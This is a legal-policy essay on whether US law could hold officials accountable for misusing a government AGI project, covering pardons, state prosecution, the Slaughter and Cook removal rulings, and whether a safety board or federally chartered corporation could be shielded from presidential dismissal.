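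The opposing view is that courts will limit immunity to the president, and that fear of prosecution deters subordinates from breaking the law. Squires recounts the main evidence for this view. In 2004 senior officials threatened to resign over warrantless wiretapping that the Justice Department had found illegal, many because they feared prosecution, and the White House backed down. After the 2020 election, Milley told two Defense Department officials that he would not mind seeing them in prison if they did anything illegal. However, Kash Patel, one of the two, became director of the FBI in 2025, and Milley needed a pardon to protect him from prosecution.

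For an AGI project, the disagreement matters most when officials use the system to investigate people. Morrison's argument offers little protection to an engineer who runs an oversized training job or helps deploy a model in a forbidden military role, since neither is law enforcement. It offers much more to an analyst who uses the model to build a criminal case against a senator on the president's orders. The person best placed to challenge the analyst would be a senator who could show that the investigation punished political speech.

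### State charges, civil suits and professional discipline

A presidential pardon has no effect on state charges. Meadows and Clark were defendants in Georgia's election case when Trump pardoned them, and the case continued until a state prosecutor dropped it later that month. State laws against hacking, eavesdropping and blackmail would cover many ways officials might misuse an AI system.

The main obstacle to state prosecution is Supremacy Clause immunity, which stops states from punishing federal officers for doing their jobs. It dates from *In re Neagle* (1890). David Neagle, a deputy marshal guarding a Supreme Court justice, shot and killed a man who had attacked the justice in a California railway restaurant. The state charged Neagle with murder, but the Court freed him because federal law authorized his actions and he had done no more than was necessary and proper.

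The charter could make this defense harder to use. An officer who does something a federal statute expressly forbids has a weak claim that federal law authorized it. Congress could weaken that claim further by stating that the charter authorizes no use of the system outside its terms and that state criminal law still applies to such uses. State prosecutors would still need evidence, and the federal government could refuse to give them classified records.

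Victims could also sue for damages, but the Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue federal officials for constitutional violations, and officials are immune unless they broke a clearly established rule. For ordinary wrongs such as invasion of privacy, federal law usually makes the government the defendant in place of the employee. Congress can remove many of these obstacles by creating a specific right to sue, as it has for victims of illegal wiretaps.

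Military discipline is a weaker check because a president can pardon offenses tried by court-martial and commands the officers who impose lesser penalties. In 2019, Trump restored the rank of Edward Gallagher, a Navy SEAL convicted of posing with a corpse. When Navy leaders planned a review that could have taken away his SEAL insignia, Trump ordered them to let Gallagher keep it.

Lawyers risk losing their licenses. A 1998 statute subjects federal attorneys to state ethics rules, and in August 2024 a disciplinary committee in Washington rejected Clark's claim that the immunity ruling protected him. Morrison thinks the claim is stronger than the committee found. The threat of losing a license might deter lawyers from approving an illegal use of the project's AI, but it wouldn't affect most software engineers, who don't have one.

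### An engineer with a promise of a pardon

Suppose the project's director tells an engineer to run the model on the private messages of an opposition candidate's staff. The charter forbids it, but the director says the president wants it done and will pardon everyone involved.

The engineer cannot get a pardon before doing the illegal work, and no court would enforce a president's promise of one. The president might die, lose interest or decide that a pardon would attract attention, so a careful engineer would ask the president to sign the pardon as soon as the work was done. The Constitution does not require a president to publish a pardon, and under *United States v. Wilson* (1833) a defendant must present it to the court, so the engineer could keep it private until prosecutors brought charges.

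The pardon would protect the engineer from federal prosecution for that search but not for one carried out the following week. It would also weaken any right to refuse to testify, because truthful answers about the search could no longer lead to a federal conviction. Congress could then ask the engineer who gave the order, though the engineer could still stay silent if the answers might support a state charge.

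Such a charge would be possible if some of the candidate's staff lived in a state with a strict eavesdropping law and a willing prosecutor. The engineer would move the case to federal court and claim immunity under *Neagle*. The charter's ban would count heavily against that claim. A Justice Department opinion calling the search lawful would help the engineer, particularly if the director had presented the search as part of a criminal investigation. The candidate's staff could also sue if they learned of the search.

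An engineer who understood all this would have good reasons to refuse. The charter could strengthen those reasons by requiring such orders in writing and protecting the jobs of people who decline. But the director needs only one person with the right access to agree, and if AI systems did more of the technical work, fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

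## Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook: whether an oversight board can be protected from dismissal

The director of an AGI project can replace an engineer who refuses an unlawful order, so Clause 3 of the example charter also gives a power of refusal to a five-member safety board. The board can halt a training run, and the president may dismiss its members only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. For ninety years, Congress had good grounds to think such protection was constitutional. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, a different majority let a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stay in office while she fought her dismissal. To keep its protection, a safety board would have to persuade judges that it resembled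 the Federal Reserve more than the FTC.

### The removal cases before 2026

The Court's first landmark ruling on dismissal was *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. The Court held the statute invalid. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that presidents cannot execute the laws alone, so they must be free to remove subordinates for whom they "can not continue to be responsible." The case did not involve a law that allowed the president to fire officials without Senate consent but only for specified reasons.

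Such a law reached the Court nine years later. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a commissioner friendlier to the New Deal, so he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, without giving any of the reasons the statute required. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It described the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, and held that Congress could protect officials who exercised "no part of the executive power." Congress later created many more agencies on the same model.

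*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) extended the protection but weakened the reasoning behind it. The justices upheld limits on dismissing an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. They asked whether the limits stopped the president from performing constitutional duties, rather than sorting officials into executive and non-executive. They also acknowledged in a footnote that the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now be considered executive to some degree.

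Later majorities used that admission against *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court rejected a double layer of protection, in which the president could not freely dismiss the securities commissioners and the commissioners could not freely dismiss the members of an accounting board. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) struck down protection for the director of an agency led by one person. By then the Court recognized only two exceptions to the president's removal power, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for inferior officers with limited duties.

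### The Slaughter decision

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic and two Republican members. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, which left the commission evenly split. In March Trump dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, the only grounds for dismissal in the statute. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three.

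Chief Justice Roberts began with the Vesting Clause, which opens Article II. In his account, the framers considered an executive council, which most states had, but chose a single president so that the public would know whom to hold responsible. Other officials would assist the president. He reasoned that if they could use the president's power against the president's wishes, they would destroy the unity the framers had chosen, so the president had to be able to dismiss them.

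Roberts then relied on the First Congress. In 1789 the House debated a draft bill to create a Department of Foreign Affairs, which said that the president could remove the department's head. James Madison's allies had those words deleted because they might imply that Congress was granting the power. The final law mentioned removal only to say what would happen to the department's papers when the president removed the secretary, which implied that he already had the power. Congress used the same approach for the departments of War and the Treasury. Roberts concluded that removal is as far beyond Congress's control as the pardon power.

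The majority classified three of the FTC's functions as executive. The agency makes rules with the force of law, for instance on which business practices are unfair. It investigates companies and judges cases against them in its own proceedings. It also sues in federal court for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Roberts called the case "not a close" one, and the majority overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

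The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect from dismissal the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court, which sit outside the regular federal judiciary, or whether inferior officers and civil servants can keep their protection. It suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because of its history. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except the part that reserved these questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of any commission that exercises executive power.

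### Accountability and the case against it

The best argument for the ruling is that when power is used badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire," as Roberts wrote. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that when several people are in charge, they can accuse one another until nobody can tell who was at fault. Suppose a protected safety board halted a training run for six months and a rival state reached AGI first. The president would blame the board, whose members might have been chosen by a predecessor, and the board would blame the project's engineers for poor test results. Voters could remove only the president, who had opposed the halt.

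Roberts also argued that an agency the president cannot control is still subject to politics. It needs money and goodwill from Congress, so it may become more obedient to congressional committees. He quoted Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, who had made a similar observation as a law professor in 2001. The AGI board would face the same problem, because it would depend for its budget and staff on the committees that wanted a say over the project. A senator with a data center in their home state might press the board as hard as a president would.

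In a dissent that Kagan and Jackson joined, Justice Sotomayor accepted that accountability is valuable but denied that the Constitution puts it above everything else. She listed stability and impartial administration among the values that Congress and presidents had balanced against it for well over a century. Presidents could still influence the FTC by choosing its chair, shaping its budget and dismissing members who did their jobs badly. In her view, the commission's priorities plainly changed from one administration to the next even when its members were protected from at-will dismissal.

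Sotomayor's historical objection is that the House in the First Congress was debating whether the Senate had to consent to a removal, and that no version of the bill would have barred Congress from limiting the president's reasons for removing an officer. She cited scholars who broadly share the majority's view of presidential power but agree with her on this point. She also noted that Hamilton, while campaigning for the Constitution, had written that the Senate's consent would be necessary to displace an officer. Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace," and that Hamilton clearly supported the president's removal power by 1793.

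The historical dispute is closer than Roberts's confident tone suggests, but that would not help a charter in the near future, because six justices have rejected the dissent's reading. The accountability argument is weaker for a secret project than for the FTC, because voters cannot blame a president for a decision they never hear about. But the majority opinion does not make the removal power depend on publicity, and Hamilton counted secrecy among the advantages of a single executive.

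Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps only because it believed no president would control them. Presidents now control all of those powers. Congress could try to take them back, but a president would probably veto the bill, so recovering a power that Congress gave away by simple majority may take two-thirds of each house. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect." He wants courts to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking and judging Congress can hand to agencies.

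### Cook and the Federal Reserve

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On August 20, 2025, the federal housing official William Pulte published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud, alleging that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Trump demanded her resignation within half an hour. Five days later he wrote that he was removing her for cause, the first time a president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

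A district judge ordered that Cook remain in office during her lawsuit, and the Supreme Court refused, 5–4, to suspend the order. Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices. The Court decided what process Cook was owed and what judges may review, but not whether she had committed fraud or whether Trump could eventually dismiss her.

The Federal Reserve Act allows removal "for cause" but does not define cause. The government argued that courts could not review the president's judgment, or that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook argued that only ineligibility or poor performance in office would count. Roberts rejected all three arguments. He held that judges may review the reason and that it must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to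 the governor's work. A court should ask whether the charge shows that the person is unfit or merely gives the president an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable.

Cook won on procedural grounds. In two cases from 1901 and 1903, the Court had said that an officer with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal, and Roberts presumed that Congress had this rule in mind when it wrote the Federal Reserve Act in 1913. A written exchange is enough if the president explains the evidence, provides a way to respond and sets a deadline. Trump's social media post, which demanded that Cook resign and linked to a news article, did not meet these requirements. Trump can still try to remove her through a proper procedure.

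The government also argued that a wrongly dismissed governor who won in court could collect only back pay. The Court held that judges may keep a governor in office while the case continues, because otherwise a president could keep an unlawfully removed governor out of office for years. In the preceding year, the Court had usually allowed dismissals to take effect during litigation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), it did so for Slaughter and for members of two other agencies, in cases where the justices thought the president was likely to win on the constitutional question.

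To explain why Cook's protection survived when Slaughter's did not, Roberts relied on the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, and the Second Bank, which followed in 1816. He saw the Federal Reserve as a modern version of these banks, with greater powers suited to a larger economy. Private shareholders owned part of both banks and chose most of their directors. The president appointed and could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Hamilton had wanted a bank that could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies," since even a suspicion of political control could ruin its credit.

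Thomas argued in dissent that the comparison fails because the early banks had no governmental power. They did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, whereas the Federal Reserve's governors write binding rules and impose penalties. He alone would have held the protection unconstitutional. Barrett took no position on that question because the government had not raised it, but she saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Kagan had made a related complaint a year earlier, when an unsigned order first described the Federal Reserve as a "quasi-private" body with its own tradition. She wrote that its independence rested on the same foundations as other agencies' independence, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

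The critics have a point, since the Federal Reserve does several things that the majority called executive when the FTC did them. Concern about the economy may explain part of the difference in treatment. Kavanaugh wrote separately that leaving the question open could cause turmoil in the US and world economies, and that he would not take that risk.

### Could an AGI board claim a similar tradition?

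A safety board's lawyers might first argue that the board has no executive power. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises such power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties," and the board would act only against the government's own project. But Frank Myers, who ran the post office in Portland, had no regulatory power over private companies either, and even Slaughter's lawyers conceded that a president must be able to dismiss an official like him. Deciding whether a federal laboratory may continue its main work is at least as much a part of running the government as managing a post office.

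The board would therefore need an exception like the Federal Reserve's. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court might judge other agencies by whether the founding generation created something comparable. Sotomayor's dissent described three bodies that could help the board's case. One was the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt. Its members included the vice president and the chief justice, and the president could not dismiss either of them from his main office. Another commission settled the states' debts from the Revolutionary War, and its decisions were final.

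The third body, which oversaw the Mint, is the closest comparison to AI safety testing because it was an outside technical check on something the government made. Under a law Congress passed in 1792, the chief justice, who had life tenure, and several senior officials attended a yearly test of sample coins. If the metal fell too far below the legal standard, the law disqualified the responsible Mint officers from holding office.

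Combined with *Cook*, these examples support a respectable argument for protecting the board from dismissal. Early Congresses protected some decisions from presidents when a short-term temptation could cause lasting harm. In the 1790s a government short of money might have been tempted to debase its coins or misuse a bank. A president racing a rival to AGI would have a similar reason to skip safety tests, with much more at stake. Roberts wrote that the central banking tradition need not be "trapped in amber," so the board's lawyers could ask courts to apply its principle to AGI.

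The argument would probably fail. Roberts considered all three bodies in *Slaughter* and found that none showed what Sotomayor claimed. The debt commissioners had no express protection from dismissal. Most members of each of the other two bodies were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss, and Roberts thought the president could also have excluded the chief justice and vice president from their extra duties. Sotomayor replied that no president had ever done so. The example charter's board would also lack the banks' most unusual feature, because private shareholders would not choose any of its members.

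A judge looking for the founding-era equivalent of a strategic AGI project would also be more likely to think of weapons than of coins. The First Congress put military affairs in a War Department and assumed that the president could dismiss its head. If a court defined the tradition as broadly as "decisions that politicians might rush," the tradition would also cover drug approvals, aviation safety and much of what the FTC does, and *Slaughter* would have very little effect.

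The best modern precedent for a protected board is the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's work. The president could remove its five civilian members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so for a generation a protected commission ran the nation's nuclear weapons laboratories. But the 1946 law also required the president's consent for making bombs and let the president order their transfer to the armed forces. Congress did not claim that the commissioners could stop a president who wanted more weapons. In any case, the *Slaughter* majority gave little weight to even long-standing modern practice.

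Congress could not easily extend the Federal Reserve's exception to the safety board by placing the board inside the Fed, because the Court warned in a footnote that it was not approving additional regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy. Even the *Slaughter* dissenters might hesitate to protect an AGI board with military responsibilities. Sotomayor wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* would not have stopped the Court from protecting a president's own constitutional functions in areas such as war and foreign affairs. Clause 3 was therefore legally uncertain even before 2026, at least for training runs that the armed forces needed.

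### What would remain after a court struck down the protection

If a member sued over a dismissal and lost, the board would still exist, because courts usually strike down only the unlawful part of a statute. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the accounting board kept its powers after losing its protection from dismissal. In *Seila Law*, seven justices agreed that the consumer bureau could continue under a director whom the president could dismiss at will. Roberts cited both cases in a footnote to *Slaughter*, and the FTC still has its full authority.

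If a court treated the AGI board the same way, a president who disliked a halt could dismiss three members, appoint replacements with the Senate's consent, and wait for the new majority to lift the halt. Often the threat of dismissal would be enough. A member who expected to lose the job over a halt might say that an alarming test result needed further study, and the public would see no dismissal.

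Some designs would become worse than no board. If a charter required the board's approval before each major step, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, a president could fill the board with allies who approved everything. Suppliers, allied governments and worried engineers might then trust approvals that the president effectively controlled. Sotomayor feared this sort of result when she accused the majority of creating an executive branch that Congress "never dreamed of establishing."

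Another possible remedy she raised is to remove the agency's executive powers and leave its members protected. The Court did something similar in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), where it changed the powers of certain patent judges to cure a flaw in their appointment. If a court did this to clause 3, the board would stay independent but could only advise. Some legislators might prefer independent advice to a halt that a president can cancel. The charter should state which they want, because otherwise judges would probably follow their usual practice and strike the protection.

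### Quorums, voting rules and confirmation

*Slaughter* concerned who may dismiss officials, not how a board must vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress can require a quorum (a minimum number of members present), more than a simple majority for important decisions, and Senate confirmation of every member.

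A quorum rule can determine whether a board keeps working after the president dismisses some of its members. The National Labor Relations Board's statute fixes its quorum at three. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members could not exercise the board's powers, although they had already decided nearly 600 cases. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, only two members remained, and the board could not decide cases for most of that year. The FTC's own rules require only a majority of the commissioners in office, so its remaining Republicans could continue without the two Democrats.

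A quorum requirement discourages a president from firing board members only if the president is worse off when the board cannot act. A president who dislikes labor regulation may be happy to see the labor board paralyzed, and a president who wants the AGI project to move quickly would likewise gain from paralyzing the board in clause 3. Combining Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints with a fixed vote count would remove that advantage, because the project would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements.

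This arrangement would give the Senate much of the influence that for-cause protection was supposed to give the board. A Senate controlled by the opposition party could insist on respected experts, refuse to confirm anyone, or demand unrelated favors. If the president's party controlled the Senate and rushed loyal replacements through, a waiting period between a member's confirmation and first vote could delay their influence, although the Senate, House and president could together change the statute.

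Two gaps would remain. First, the Constitution lets presidents fill vacancies temporarily while the Senate is in recess, and a statute cannot abolish that power. But under *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), a recess of less than ten days is normally too short, and the Senate can avoid longer ones by holding brief sessions. Second, a president could get around a rule that reserves seats for each party by nominating a member of the opposing party who shares the administration's views on AI, or by dismissing the minority members. Sotomayor cited the FTC as proof that dismissals can defeat such a rule.

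Fixed procedures are a more modest safeguard, but they rest on firmer law. The charter could require the board to record its test results, give written reasons, and then wait 30 days before lifting a halt. These rules would bind members even if the president could dismiss them. A court could also check whether the board had followed them, as long as somebody had standing to bring the case. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements may leave an agency slow or unable to act. A president in an AGI race would make the same complaint, so the charter would need the kind of emergency waiver that Justice Jackson preferred in the steel case.

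### Protecting people below the board

Congress might do better to protect lower-ranking officials. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court upheld limits on dismissing a naval engineer appointed by a department head, and *Slaughter* did not overrule that case. A charter could create a chief safety inspector under the project's director, with power to examine any system and protection against dismissal without good reason.

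An inferior officer must have a superior. In *Arthrex*, the patent judges had too much power for inferior officers because no superior could review their decisions. An inspector who could stop a training run without review by a superior would probably be a principal officer, and under *Slaughter* the president could dismiss principal officers of this kind at will. If the director could overrule the inspector, the inspector's protection from dismissal might survive, but the president could tell the director to overrule. The inspector's independence would then mainly make the disagreement visible. Requiring any reversal to be in writing, with a copy to Congress, would discourage reversals.

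Even this protection is less secure than it was. Sotomayor argued that the majority's reasoning has no obvious limit, because Roberts quoted Madison's view that a chain of dependence should run from the president down to "the lowest officers." At oral argument, the government's lawyer agreed that it applied to inferior officers. Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that a 2026 rule had already moved tens of thousands of civil service positions into a category with less protection, on the ground that they influence policy. Officials could also describe an AI safety researcher's job as influencing policy.

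Who appoints an official may also affect whether the president can dismiss them. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads or courts appoint inferior officers, and the Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether a president can personally dismiss such an officer. The Librarian of Congress appointed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office. She remained in office during her lawsuit over her dismissal after the Supreme Court declined to intervene, though the justices said they were not ruling on the merits. If judges appointed the AGI project's inspector, a president would at least have to argue for the power to dismiss that inspector. *Morrison v. Olson* approved a prosecutor appointed by judges, but that decision now looks vulnerable for the reasons Goldsmith gave.

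### The inspectors general dismissed in 2025

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants one for an AGI project. They have never had for-cause protection. The president only has to notify Congress before removing one, and a 2008 law set the notice period at 30 days. In 2022, after Trump removed several in his first term, Congress also required the president to give detailed, case-specific reasons.

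On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in short emails, citing changing priorities, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had plainly broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because he could then notify Congress and dismiss them again 30 days later.

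For the AGI project, a notice requirement would be most useful if it gave Congress time to act before an inspector lost access to the records. A month would be enough for a committee to hear testimony, if its members had clearance and were willing to hear it. But Trump ignored the requirement and suffered no practical penalty. After *Slaughter*, a president could also argue that even a waiting period limits the removal power, because it keeps an unwanted official in office. *Cook* does not refute this argument, because the notice and hearing in that case were part of a form of tenure the Court had found constitutional.

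Congress could attach a more useful consequence to a breach by writing a charter that requires the project to preserve all the inspector's files and send Congress any unfinished reports on the day of any dismissal. The president could still choose the next inspector, but it would be harder to suppress an investigation by firing the current one.

### A clause that ends the project's authority

Gorsuch's ratchet would be a serious problem for a charter. Congress might authorize an AGI project only because it expected an independent board to oversee it. If a court then struck down the board's protection from dismissal, the president would keep the project, and Congress would need enough votes to override a veto to take the authority back. A lapse clause would avoid this by ending the authority automatically if a court struck down the protection. The president would then have to ask Congress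 for a new law.

Congress has planned ahead in this way before. The deficit law in *Bowsher v. Synar* gave budget-cutting duties to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress suspected that this might be unconstitutional, so it included a substitute procedure, which the Court put into effect when it struck down the original. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), Kavanaugh wrote, in a passage that two other justices joined, that courts should follow a statute's own instructions about which parts survive when others are struck down. There is therefore a good chance that courts would enforce a lapse clause triggered by a court judgment.

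But a court judgment could come too late. Slaughter lost her job in March 2025, and the Supreme Court did not rule until fifteen months later. Congress might instead suspend the project's authority as soon as a president dismissed a member without a permitted reason. The president would object that this punishes the use of a constitutional power. Congress could answer that it had no duty to create the project and had left the president free to dismiss anyone. No court has decided the issue, but the *Slaughter* majority's distrust of indirect limits makes the president more likely to win.

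The clause should also avoid a disorderly shutdown. If all funding and authority ended at once, security staff might have to leave a dangerous model unguarded. A safer version would end only the power to train or deploy stronger systems and would continue funding for secure storage and monitoring.

It would be easier to find a plaintiff for this provision than for most of the charter, because a dismissed board member loses a salary and an office, as Myers and Slaughter did. If the government's lawyers proved that the protection was unconstitutional, they would win the case, but the project would lose its authority. They might therefore prefer to argue that the president had good cause, and a judge could then examine the reason for the dismissal.

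## Amtrak and other federally chartered bodies: whether a corporation can be kept apart from the president

Clause 4 of the example charter gives the project to a corporation with its own directors, staff and accounts. If that corporation counted as private, or at least as outside the executive branch, its directors might not be subject to the removal power that the Supreme Court recognized in *Slaughter*. Congress has created corporations for public purposes since 1791. It has often declared in their founding statutes that they are not part of the government, but courts have given those declarations limited weight.

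### Who owns the corporation and who chooses its directors

Federal corporations range from companies that the government owns outright to private associations with little more than a certificate from Congress. The table shows how Congress originally set up six of them, except that it describes Amtrak's board as of 2015 and the Institute of Peace's board as of early 2025.

| Body | Owner | Who chooses the directors | Who can replace them |
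|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority (1933), a power company | Federal government | President, with Senate consent | President |
| Amtrak (1970), the passenger railroad | Mostly the federal government | President chooses seven of nine; the transportation secretary also sits | President, for the seven |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting (1967) | Nobody; it was a nonprofit | President, with Senate consent | The statute did not say |
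| US Institute of Peace (1984) | Nobody; it is a nonprofit | President chooses 12 of 15, with Senate consent; three officials sit automatically | President, but only on limited grounds |
| Comsat (1962), a satellite company | Private shareholders | Shareholders chose 12 of 15; the president chose three | Shareholders, by annual vote for their 12 |
| Boy Scouts of America (1916) | Nobody; it is a nonprofit | The organization itself | The organization itself |

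A president could not easily set up a government corporation without Congress. A 1945 law bars federal agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation to act for them unless a statute specifically authorizes it. Congress would therefore have some bargaining power over the design in clause 4.

### The two Amtrak rulings

In November 1992 the artist Michael Lebron signed a contract to display his work on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. The work attacked the Coors brewing family's support for right-wing causes. An Amtrak vice president rejected it under a policy against political advertising on that billboard, according to *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (Amtrak)*, an account by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented Lebron. He sued under the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. Amtrak replied that Congress had declared that it was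 not a government agency.

Lebron won at the Supreme Court in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), with one justice dissenting. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law, did so to further governmental objectives, and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Congress may still decide whether ordinary statutes on agency procedure apply to its corporation, but it cannot settle citizens' constitutional rights by declaring that the corporation is not part of the government. Otherwise, the government could avoid its constitutional duties by forming a corporation.

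The second case concerned Amtrak's power over other companies. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together. Freight railroads own much of the track that Amtrak uses, and one that delayed passenger trains could face an investigation and damages. The freight railroads argued that Congress had unlawfully given regulatory power to a private competitor. An appeals court agreed, relying on the statute's description of Amtrak as a for-profit company outside the government.

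The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Justice Anthony Kennedy looked at who controlled Amtrak in practice and concluded that it was governmental for separation-of-powers purposes as well. The transportation secretary held all its preferred stock and most of its common stock, and the executive branch believed the president could dismiss the appointed directors at will. Congress had dictated details as small as a route between Louisiana and Florida. Amtrak had also needed subsidies every year, totaling more than $41 billion in its first 43 years.

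An AGI corporation with directors chosen by the president, goals set by statute and money from Congress would almost certainly be governmental under both rulings. The Constitution would then protect anyone the corporation censored or searched, whatever Congress called it. But governmental status would weaken clause 4, because a governmental body that exercises executive power has to answer to the president.

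Justice Samuel Alito added in a concurrence that if Amtrak is part of the government, its leaders may have to take the constitutional oath and receive presidential commissions, as other federal officers do. He was also troubled that Amtrak's directors chose its president, who then sat on the board and could cast a deciding vote. Someone with that power looks like a principal officer, whom the other directors could not appoint. An AGI corporation could avoid this problem by keeping its hired chief executive off the board.

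The *Lebron* test requires government control of a corporation to be permanent. The government has controlled the mortgage company Fannie Mae since 2008 through a conservatorship, a form of legal supervision for a troubled company. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), an appeals court held that the company was still private for constitutional purposes because the control was not permanent. By the same reasoning, a president who took temporary control of a failing AI developer might direct it for years without making it subject to the Bill of Rights. No court has considered such a case, and if officials ordered the company to censor someone, that person could still argue that the government was responsible.

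### Research without executive power

A corporation can belong to the government for some purposes and still lack executive power. Chief Justice Roberts allowed for this in *Slaughter*. He cited an earlier opinion in which Scalia saw no strict constitutional obstacle to a "branchless" agency with no governmental power. He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. In part III-B, which five justices joined, the Supreme Court added that offices created by Congress do not all carry "executive or even sovereign power." Roberts gave the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University as examples of congressionally chartered bodies.

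But when an agency carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties," Roberts wrote, it exercises executive power. Together, the two passages suggest that a corporation would be easier to insulate from the president if it only trained models, studied them and published results. But such a corporation could not inspect a competitor's data center or order a rival developer to pause. If Congress let it seize computing power or license other companies' models, the president would have to be able to dismiss its leaders.

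The part about regulation follows closely from the holding in *Slaughter*. It is a strong inference that the president must also control a corporation that runs AI weapons. Using weapons abroad regulates nobody at home, but it falls under the president's military command. The exemption for research is much less certain. Roberts named private associations that do not do the government's work, and he declined to define the limits of executive power. A court could easily decide that spending public money to reach AGI before a rival state is executive work, even if the project never gives an order to a private company.

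Congress would have a better case for keeping a body apart from the president if that body only informed Congress. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court distinguished enforcing the law from investigating and reporting, which can aid lawmaking. Congress ran an Office of Technology Assessment until it cut off the funding in 1995. A similar office could test the AGI project's models and report the results to legislators, and a president would have little claim to choose its head. But it could not stop a training run, and it would need the project's cooperation to get the models.

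### The limit on giving government power to private bodies

Congress might instead make the corporation truly private, with shareholders who choose most of the directors. The president would then have no officers to dismiss, but the Constitution limits Congress's power to let private parties regulate others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. It objected especially to giving this power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the companies they regulated.

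Alito relied on the same principle in the 2015 Amtrak case. The statute provided for binding arbitration if Amtrak and the railroad agency could not agree on standards, but it did not say who the arbitrator would be. Alito considered the provision unconstitutional if the arbitrator could be a private person. Even the government accepted that Congress cannot delegate regulatory authority to a private entity.

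When the case returned to the appeals court, the freight railroads won again. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported them, one ground for the decision was that the arbitrator's appointment was unconstitutional. The court also held that Congress had violated due process by letting Amtrak, a company with its own commercial interests, help regulate its competitors. In 2018 the court struck down the arbitration provision but kept the rest of the law, because without arbitration the railroad agency could refuse any standard it disliked.

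That outcome would affect an AGI corporation even if courts treated it as governmental. If the corporation competed with private developers for chips, those developers would have a strong due process argument against letting it allocate the chips. An agency without a commercial stake would need the final say, and after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss that agency's leaders.

A private corporation could still give advice. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company calculates the expected costs, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. Congress could similarly let a private laboratory recommend safety standards for AI models, but an official under the president's control would decide whether to adopt them.

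### How insulated bodies fared in 2025 and 2026

Congress described the US Institute of Peace as an "independent, nonprofit, national institute." The institute sponsors research and training and brings together parties to foreign conflicts, but it regulates nobody. In February 2025 Trump ordered it to shrink to the minimum required by law. On March 14 he dismissed its appointed directors without citing any of the permitted grounds. The three remaining board members, who included the secretaries of state and defense, replaced the institute's president and transferred its headquarters to another federal agency.

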